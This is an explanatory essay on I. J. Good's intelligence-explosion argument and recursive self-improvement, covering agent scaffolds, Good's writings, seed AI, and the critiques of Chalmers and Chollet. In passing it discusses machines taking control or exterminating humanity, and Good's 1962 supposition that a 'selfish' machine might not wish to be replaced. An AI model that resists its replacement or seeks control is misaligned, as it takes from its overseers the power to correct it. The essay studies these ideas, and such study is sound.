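# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and AI that rewrites its own source code

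## What a program is made of, and what it means for one to improve itself

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that an AI that rewrites its own source code can improve itself faster and more reliably than people can enhance their brains. They reasoned that such an AI, unlike a person, can read and change everything it consists of, and that its hardware, unlike a brain, gives the same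 output every time.

Both claims depend on what changes when a program "improves itself". A current AI system has several parts, and most of them can change while the others stay the same.

### The parts of an AI system

Source code is the text of a program, written as instructions in a human-readable language such as Python. Another program, a compiler or an interpreter, turns those instructions into operations of a chip. The chips, memory and wiring are the hardware. A running program also stores data that its programmer never wrote, such as an account balance or the position in a game of draughts. A system's state is everything it has stored at a given moment that determines what it does next. The code is stored with this data, so a program can open a file of its own code and change it.

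In a conventional program, a programmer wrote the rules. In a neural network the programmer wrote only a long series of simple arithmetic steps: take a list of numbers, multiply each by another number, add up the products, pass the sum through a fixed function, and hand the result to the next layer. For one unit of the network, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the step is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

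The w's and the b are the weights. The source code sets how many there are and how they connect, but not their values. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. A large one has many billions of weights.

The values come from a training run. The weights start out more or less at random. The training code feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the text that actually follows, and computes a single number, the loss L, which is larger the worse the prediction was. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

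w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size, and it repeats this on more text an enormous number of times. The procedure goes by the name of gradient descent. Nobody picks any individual weight, and a programmer who opens the finished file finds numbers without comments. Compute is the amount of calculation available for all this: for the training run, for the experiments that lead up to it, and for running the model afterwards.

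By itself, a language model only continues text. To repair a program or search the web, it needs ordinary code around it that passes it instructions, carries out the commands it writes, keeps notes between sessions and determines when to stop. This code is the scaffold, and engineers call the model and scaffold together an agent. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, a repository of source code. In that paper, θ stays fixed while Σ changes from one generation of the agent to the next.

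Suppose such an agent fixes bugs in a company's software, and the company's tests sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. The model writes a short script that runs each test ten times and reports only the failures that recur. It saves the script in the folder where its scaffold keeps tools, and the agent works better from the next session on. The scaffold has one new file, so the agent's source code and state have changed. The weights, the code that trained them, and the chips are unchanged. Deleting the script would restore the old agent.

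*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) uses a case much like this one to argue that an agent with frozen weights can still widen the range of improvements open to it. Once the script exists, the agent can use it in every later round to check repairs it couldn't check before. The paper also assumes, but does not measure, a ceiling on the quality that any scaffold the model can build could reach with those weights. The assumption is plausible, since better tools can only partly make up for a model's weaknesses.

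An agent can also change its weights indirectly, by choosing training examples or settings that gradient descent then uses to compute new values. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes this as the usual method and tries an alternative, in which the model writes a program that edits the weights directly.

All this makes "rewriting its own source code" a more slippery phrase than it was when Yudkowsky took it up. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) objected early on that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. For language models, the reader was right about where most of the system lies. (The same reader granted that an AI might still build a better AI. It was the "self" part that might not work.)

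### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use the word "self-improvement" for at least four things. The most familiar is learning within a fixed design. A network in training gets better at predicting text, but its layout and the rule for adjusting its weights stay as the programmers wrote them. In the survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) puts genetic algorithms in the same class. These programs generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and vary them. Their performance improves quickly at first and then more slowly, while the search algorithm itself stays the same.

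A system that edits its own code can change more about itself, including the procedure it follows. But edits don't always improve a program. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its code each time it copies itself, so that detection software will not recognise it, but still does exactly what it did before. The agent with the test script, by contrast, edited its code and became better at its job.

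Good's intelligence explosion can happen without a machine changing its own code, because the machine can design a separate successor instead. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes a plan to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a very gifted baby, school it, explain to it how it is built, and then have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. The first machine stays unchanged. This is also the closest description of what AI companies now do. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

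Yampolskiy observes that after enough rounds of rewriting, most of a program's original code will be gone, and it is then unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests keeping the initials RSI but having them stand for "recursive source-code improvement". Whether a program overwrites itself with a better one or saves the better one separately makes little difference to how capable the machines become, but it may matter to the machine. Good noticed in 1962 that a "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, so he proposed allowing it to improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

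An AI system can become larger just by acquiring hardware. With twice as many chips, it can run twice as many copies of itself without changing its code or weights. Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive improvement, because buying more memory doesn't make a system better at improving itself, whereas inventing a faster kind of memory would count. This distinction is a little too sharp, since more compute lets a system try out more changes to its own design in a week, which is surely part of being good at self-improvement. But the owner has to pay for the chips and somebody has to build them, so money and factory capacity limit this kind of growth unless the system also gets better at using the chips.

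### Recursive and merely repeated improvement

Yampolskiy's phrase for the recursive case is that the system "gets better at getting better". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives a more exact account. He divides any process of improvement into an improver and the material that it works on. In what he calls a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant and the material builds on itself. Human culture is his example: each discovery makes further discoveries easier, so knowledge piles up faster and faster, yet the brains that do the discovering have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent. (Four years later Yudkowsky, in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006), warned that he had since changed many of the opinions in that paper, but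 he kept using the contrast between a constant improver and a changing one.)

*Hard Takeoff* puts the contrast in terms of a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year receives returns that grow in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly return and t the time. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds has returns that depend on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt)

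when y starts at 1. On $100 at ten per cent a year, the spender has received $300 after thirty years. The reinvestor, adding the interest once a year, has gained about $1,645. Yudkowsky did not offer the equation as a forecast, and he thought that no mathematics would predict the course of a self-improving AI in numbers. What the bond illustrates is the effect of connecting the output of a process to its input.

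It also assumes that the thousandth dollar earns as much as the first, and the equivalent isn't guaranteed for improvements to software. An optimising compiler, which looks for ways to make the programs it translates run faster, can be applied to its own source code. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The compiler has improved itself repeatedly, but the passes made it faster without making it better at finding improvements, so the process wasn't recursive in any sense that matters for an explosion.

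The test script falls between the bond and the compiler. If the agent uses it only on the company's software, the agent has only become better at its job. If the agent also uses it to check later changes to its own scaffold, it has become better at improving itself in one small way. Yudkowsky expected most early cases to be like this. In 2002 he wrote that an improvement to an AI may allow it to go back and improve one of its own components, but that this second gain need not make a third one possible. He also wrote that while the AI is responsible for only a few small parts of itself, the effects will be small compared with what the programmers contribute.

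Some definitions also require the gains to grow. Yampolskiy writes that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time, and he knew of no such software in 2015. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, likewise describes each step as yielding exponentially more than the last. But whether the gains grow is an empirical question, and a definition shouldn't assume the answer. It is better to call improvement recursive when a system repeatedly improves the abilities it uses to improve itself or build its successor, whether the gains grow, hold steady or die away.

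The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous about who does the work. According to the Los Angeles Times, some AI companies use it whenever an AI contributes to making models, while others reserve it for an AI that does the whole job without people. Yampolskiy calls it direct when the system itself is responsible for every modification and indirect when, for example, human scientists and programs share the task. One company can therefore report that recursive self-improvement has begun while a rival denies it, and both may have the facts right.

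### Seed AI

Yudkowsky calls a system built to run the direct version a "seed AI". In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) says he invented the term and defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create new "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. So the loop he had in mind was in software, running on existing machines. LessWrong's entry on seed AI also requires that no human intervenes.

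In 2002 Yudkowsky cautioned against taking the word "seed" to mean that an AI could grow from very little. He did not think that a program without intelligence could make itself intelligent, and he called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He described a series of stages. At first the AI contributes no more to its own development than an optimising compiler would. Then it understands and improves a handful of its components, which hardly speeds up the project. Later it does a significant share of the work, but the programmers still make nearly all the creative progress. After that it makes the same kind of improvements as they do, only fewer or worse ones. Past this stage, progress could eventually continue without any programmers.

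A language model that edits its scaffold meets part of the 1999 definition. It can read the scaffold's code, often understand it, and rewrite it. But it has no comparable understanding of its weights, and its makers did not design it to improve itself. AI companies build neural networks, which the LessWrong entry on recursive self-improvement lists among the architectures for which self-improvement would be harder because nobody designed them for it.

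Two separate questions remain: whether such a loop would keep accelerating or peter out, and whether software is better suited than brains to run it. On the first, J. Storrs Hall (2007) points out in *Self-Improving AI* that even if people can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. On the second, Good did not tie the explosion to software alone. He wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women.

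## How Good arrived at the intelligence explosion

Good developed the idea of an intelligence explosion in four texts published between 1951 and 1965. The first is a remark about programming in a book review, and the last is a long monograph, mostly about memory and meaning. Later writers usually quote only one paragraph of the monograph, so they miss how early he saw that the explosion could end badly and what sort of machine he expected to start it.

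### Codebreaker and statistician

Good was born Isadore Jacob Gudak in December 1916 to Polish Jews living in London. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge, and in May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he worked with Alan Turing for nearly two years on German naval messages. The Germans enciphered these with the Enigma machine, whose settings changed almost daily. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book for which he interviewed Good's friends, that Turing saw it was easier to rule out wrong settings than to calculate the right ones. The codebreakers therefore needed a way to add up many small, inconclusive clues.

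Turing and Good used Bayesian statistics, which few statisticians accepted at the time. A Bayesian starts with a probability for a hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. In logarithms, the revision is a simple addition:

log odds of H after the evidence = log odds of H before it + log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

H is the hypothesis, for example that a certain decoding table is correct, and E is a piece of evidence. Good called the last term the weight of evidence, and it is positive when the evidence is more likely if H is true than if H is false. Good himself found such evidence when he noticed that German telegraphists, who had to add dummy letters to part of each message, favoured some letters over others. A table that produced the popular letters was therefore probably correct.

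He later joined the mathematician Max Newman's group, which used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, and in 1947 he followed Newman to Manchester University. From 1948 to 1959 he worked in government codebreaking again and consulted briefly for IBM. He held a fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, from 1964, and in 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech, where he taught statistics until 1994. He died in 2009.

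Barrat suggests that Good, having seen machines help win a war, might naturally have hoped for another machine that would solve the problems of the 1960s. He grants that Bletchley Park did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and he quotes nothing from Good that directly links the two. In his own texts, Good develops the idea first from programming and then from neural networks.

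### From self-programming to an explosion

In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, published in the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Good (1951) reviewed Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether anyone would build machines that "think for themselves", meaning machines that handle symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. Good answered that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently. They would need only a suitable programme, with some random numbers in the store. Such a machine might become a "modern oracle". He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior if it could do its own programming.

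Good named a threshold in the review but did not describe an intelligence explosion, since he did not claim that a machine past the threshold would go on to program itself better and better. Even so, he cited this page for the idea in both the 1962 essay and the monograph. The review is the only one of the four texts in which the threshold is a machine's command of its own software. In the others, a machine designs a new machine or grows by adding equipment. On this point, Good's 1951 view is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than his 1965 view is.

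The idea of an intelligence explosion first appears in a lecture that Good gave at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. (Barrat writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, but the lecture took place more than a year earlier.) *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) examined the perceptron, a simple neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A grid of sensory points, each on or off, connects at random to a layer of "association units", which connect to a few response units. An experimenter can teach the perceptron to tell squares from circles without defining a square, by strengthening the association units that led to a correct response.

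Good was not very impressed with the results so far. Rosenblatt had recently announced that his new mathematical work superseded his old work, and that the new work was also incorrect. Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions began with the choice of a good name and the publicity it brought. But Good thought it was reasonable to aim for a machine that would form concepts its designers had not programmed into it and might not understand.

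In the lecture, Good also defined learning in a way that bears directly on self-improvement. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method of modification a procedure of type II. Learning of type II improves that method, and so on for higher types. More than forty years later, Yudkowsky drew nearly the same distinction, between a process whose improver stays constant and one whose improver changes. Good did not connect the idea with the explosion, but used it to guess why the cortex of the brain has layers.

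On the last page, Good wrote that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He thought that whether this leads to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race depends on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

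Good expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little real use until it came near a "critical size", so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Contrary to his premise, people have found plenty of uses for machines that fall far short of ultraintelligence. This has given them the longer transition he hoped for, but through neural networks, which he had expected to be useless until late.

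In the lecture, Good also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and about 1988. This guess assumed that such a brain would come within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

### Lizard, baby and baby Newton

In 1962 Good published "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence" in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited with two colleagues. The paper describes a plan for a gifted machine that goes to school and then designs its successor. Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was the first step, getting a machine to the level of a small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts". After that, he thought, a machine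 with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more.

Good used the time evolution took over each step as a measure of how hard that step is. The measure is rough, but his example of draughts is apt, because computers of the day could already play the game and none could do what a lizard does. His argument is weaker for the last step, from an average brain to one like Newton's. That step may have required little further evolution, but engineers who can build an average brain won't necessarily know what to change.

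In a note, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, so he was describing the speed of discovery more than the intelligence of the machines. He expected great advances month after month in fields such as medicine, with human scientists perhaps playing only a minor part. A single generation of machines well above human level could bring that about, even if their successors were hardly any better. The phrase "intelligence explosion" does not occur in the essay. An editor of the anthology objected in brackets that some problems, and he gave psychical research as an example, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway.

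The essay is more hopeful than the lecture about who would control the machines. Good thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But if America and Russia built the first two, he expected them to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join into a single machine. (The tone of all this is playful. He ends the passage with "Oracles of the world unite!")

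Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He estimated the cost in dollars only as a rough power of ten, and called it "cheap at the price". The estimate was high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He added that it might be too high, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

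If he were wrong, Good wrote, people might have to make do with machines that had immense memory but little intelligence. These machines would still transform research and trade, and they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good thought machine intelligence probably wasn't limited in this way.

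### The monograph of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He completed a first draft in April 1963 and the final version in May 1964. It appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, which has a 1965 copyright, but the work is also dated 1966.

Good's monograph opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good offers little support for this. He states that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might be able to solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. Barrat thinks Good meant the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which is likely enough for 1963, but Good doesn't say so in the monograph.

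Good tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100,000 million. The machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, without first seeing the machine.

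Since a megakeynes is a billion times a millikeynes, the smaller sum would be a fair bet at one chance in a billion of success, if success were sure to be good. The uncertain sign spoils this calculation. Suppose that a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good. Let p be the chance of building the machine and q the chance that, once built, it turns out well. Then the expected gain is

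p(2q − 1) megakeynes

less the cost. It is negative whenever q is below one half, however cheap the attempt. Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether the machine could feel pain and whether anyone should dismantle it when it became obsolete. He did not estimate q.

Good's forecast was now vaguer than in 1959 or 1962. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once, because the brain works that way to a far greater extent than any computer of the time did. He allowed that reliable components might make this unnecessary. The machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer for work that people can reduce to formal rules. He suggested using tiny short-range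 radios for the wiring. Two artificial neurons would connect by tuning to nearly the same frequency, and the more accurate the tuning, the stronger the connection.

The machine would learn much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement. Each artificial synapse, or connection, would have a fixed set of possible strengths. After a successful use it would have a small chance of moving up one step, and after long disuse a small chance of moving down one. The machine would also need to use ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

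All this takes up only a few pages, while roughly forty of the fifty-two pages before the references are about communication, meaning, recall and the brain. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that tend to become active together. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that many assemblies share. A person can recognise a cow by different sets of its properties on different occasions. In Good's theory, each property activates certain subassemblies, which together activate the assembly for "cow". He compared this to finding a document by its index terms. The search starts from a prior probability for each document, and each term raises or lowers the logarithm of that probability, much as each clue did at Bletchley Park.

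The same arithmetic yields a definition of meaning. As a first approximation, Good represented the meaning of a statement S by the values of

log [P(A | told that S is true) / P(A | told that S is false)]

where A is the next assembly to become dominant in the listener's brain. The listener's current train of thought and frame of mind are the same in both probabilities. The formula is a weight of evidence, and it measures how far the statement steers what the listener thinks next.

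He thought that brains store meanings to save space. If people can word each proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. A machine would have the same reason to store meanings. But its designers would not have to solve the problems of semantics first, because a network with the right parameters might pick up meanings as a child does.

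Good was wrong about the dates. His central guess in 1958 and his guess in 1962 were both for the late 1970s, and the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. He also expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed in 2000. He was right about several points of design that were far from obvious. The most capable AI systems today are very large, expensive neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware and are good with language, and nobody wrote a theory of semantics into them. They differ from his machine in how they learn, because a language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting text, with reinforcement coming later, and gradient descent calculates a change for each weight, whereas Good would have left the changes to chance. Engineers also didn't need the detailed understanding of the brain that he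 was trying to supply. Good had estimated the cost of the neurons, but he had no way to estimate how long it would take to find a good way of training them.

### Turing and von Neumann

Others before Good had expected machines to surpass people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Turing warning the same year that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing said that people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments.

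Turing gave reasons why machines would overtake people, but not why they would keep accelerating afterwards. The long life and good conversation he cited would let a machine learn more without making it a better learner. Good added that designing machines is itself one of the intellectual tasks at which the machine would excel. Barrat reports that the two men had discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, so it is hard to say who thought of what first.

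Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and another pioneer of computing, about how ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the remark in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and notes that von Neumann appears to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. Without superhuman intellect, von Neumann was extrapolating a trend without giving a cause that would keep it going. Good gave a cause, and his version doesn't depend on whether progress was already speeding up.

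### Reception and second thoughts

In the monograph, Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. The film director Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer turns on its crew. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, treated the idea mathematically in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). If machines of human ability do the research that makes machines faster, each doubling of their speed can take less time than the one before. If the doublings take four years, then two, then one, and so on, infinitely many fit within eight years. Solomonoff called the date at which such a model reaches infinity the "infinity point". Good claimed that each machine could design a better one, but he left open how long this would take and how much better the next would be.

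Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience in 1993 with a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He took the word "singularity" from von Neumann and the idea of a runaway from Good, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is fair to the paragraph Vinge quotes, where Good says only that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but less fair to Good himself, who had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958.

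Good later grew more pessimistic. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person and which nobody read out at the ceremony. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat. In the passage Barrat prints, Good says he wrote the monograph's opening sentence "during the Cold War". He now suspects that the right word in it is "extinction", not "survival". In his view, rivalry between countries leaves people unable to stop the machines from taking over, and "we are lemmings".

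Barrat calls this a U-turn. The evidence for it is one short note that uses the verb "suspects", but the note is in Good's own words and there is no reason to doubt it. Good had already raised the danger forty years before 1998, and in the monograph he had declined to say whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He had changed his mind about rivalry between states, which in 1962 he expected to end with the American and Russian machines joining together. He did not withdraw his prediction of an intelligence explosion, since the machine would have to exist to cause an extinction. The statistics department at Virginia Tech reissued three pages of the monograph as a technical report in 2005, with "survival" still in the first sentence.

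## Good's argument, premise by premise

Good needed only three sentences of his 1965 monograph to argue for an intelligence explosion. Written out as steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. (This is the definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
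4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So nobody need ever invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good left at least five assumptions unstated:

- Somebody can build a first ultraintelligent machine.
- A machine that designs better than any person can design a machine better than itself.
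- Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.
- The gains do not shrink towards a limit.
- The machines will actually design their successors.

Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind needs only the assumption that somebody can build an ultraintelligent machine, because such a machine by definition far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. The explosion concerns how much further its successors go.

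Good also doesn't say what the "even better machines" are better than. They might be better than any machine people could design, or better than the machine that designs them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why these come to the same thing at the first step. If the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. People designed the machine itself, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. (This assumes that a better designer produces better designs, and not just the same designs sooner or more cheaply.)

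But the reasoning works only once. A machine designed the second machine, so even if the second machine is better than people at design, it may not be better than the machine that designed it. For the series to continue, each more intelligent machine also has to be better at designing intelligent machines. Good says nothing about this, but Chalmers makes it an explicit premise.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

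Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least average human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

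"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an existing capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the argument true but almost trivial.

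Chalmers offers two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument on the grounds that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution here tells them little about the difficulty. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers takes such worries seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on brain simulation.

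The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Ordinary programming and machine learning are probably extendible. Today's language models come from machine learning, which engineers can extend with a better training procedure, more text or more compute, so this premise seems more plausible now than in 2010.

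The step from AI+ to AI++ carries most of the weight. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of their intelligence. Chalmers then assumes a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Since AI₀ could create something δ times as intelligent as itself, AI₁ can too, and so can AI₂. After n generations,

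intelligence of AIₙ ≥ δⁿ × intelligence of AI₀

If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to hold until machines are far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, like the one between Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But this is a single comparison, and Turing also had an unusual education and unusual colleagues. Even if it shows a large return to intelligence at one point on the scale, the argument requires a large return at every point for dozens of generations. Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis is perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to resist.

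### One machine against a civilisation

Good compares his machine with "any man however clever", but no one person could build such a machine. Suppose it takes ten thousand people, together with their universities, chip factories and published papers. A machine that designs better than any one of them may still design worse than all of them together, so it may not be able to design anything better than itself.

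François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the widely used neural network software Keras, made this objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was later named. Chollet wrote that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, through countless people and their books, computers and mathematics. He argued that such an AI will be no more able than any one person to develop an AI greater than itself. It will contribute to civilisation, as people do, and civilisation will go on improving its AIs at the roughly linear pace he thought it had always kept.

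*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using aids such as technological artefacts. Good's definition compares the intelligence of machines and people, but building an AI takes techne.

Yudkowsky replied that Chollet's argument depends on a false general rule, that no single system can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without any record of human games, and became far better than any person. Yudkowsky also argued that people combine their intelligence poorly when they work together. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed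 this to how little information speech carries between brains. Good had made much the same point in 1962, when he wrote that machines that communicate directly could act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees. If the connection were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

The games refute the general rule, but they are weak evidence about AI research. A program can play Go against itself repeatedly inside a computer, and the rules determine who has won. The designer of a new AI system usually has to use compute and time to train and test it before finding out whether it is better. This difference gives Chollet a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's question about what makes building an AI different from winning at chess.

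A better reply is that one machine need not compete with the whole of civilisation. The machine can use the same books and software as people. Its owners can also copy it, so once one machine can do a researcher's job, thousands can. The right comparison is between a community of machines with all its tools and a community of people with all of theirs. Good's argument still works if we replace "any man" with "any organisation of people". But this is a much higher threshold, so an explosion that depends on it would start later than Good's wording suggests.

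### Always better, but not necessarily far better

Suppose that the machines do form a series in which each is better than its designer. Human intelligence might still not fall much further behind. Take an imaginary scale on which the first ultraintelligent machine scores 1,000. It designs a successor that is 100 points better, which designs one 50 points better still, and the next gains are 25, 12.5 and so on. After n generations the total gain is

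100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

which is always less than 200. Every machine is better than the one before, and none ever reaches 1,200. If the gains had stayed at 100, the third successor would have passed 1,200 and later ones would have passed any score one cares to name.

Chalmers gives a similar series in percentages. If a 10 per cent increase leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines end up only about 21 per cent above the starting point. But shrinking gains do not always add up to a limited total. If the gains are 100, 100/2, 100/3, 100/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number. This growth is still too slow to call an explosion, because the first 1,000 points take 12,367 generations.

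The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument was unsound because ever smaller increases from one machine to the next would reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it improves on the last by at least a fixed amount. His logic is right, but the definition cannot guarantee that such a machine is always possible, so McDermott's doubt now applies to the premise that it is. Settling that doubt would require measuring how much harder each improvement is than the last.

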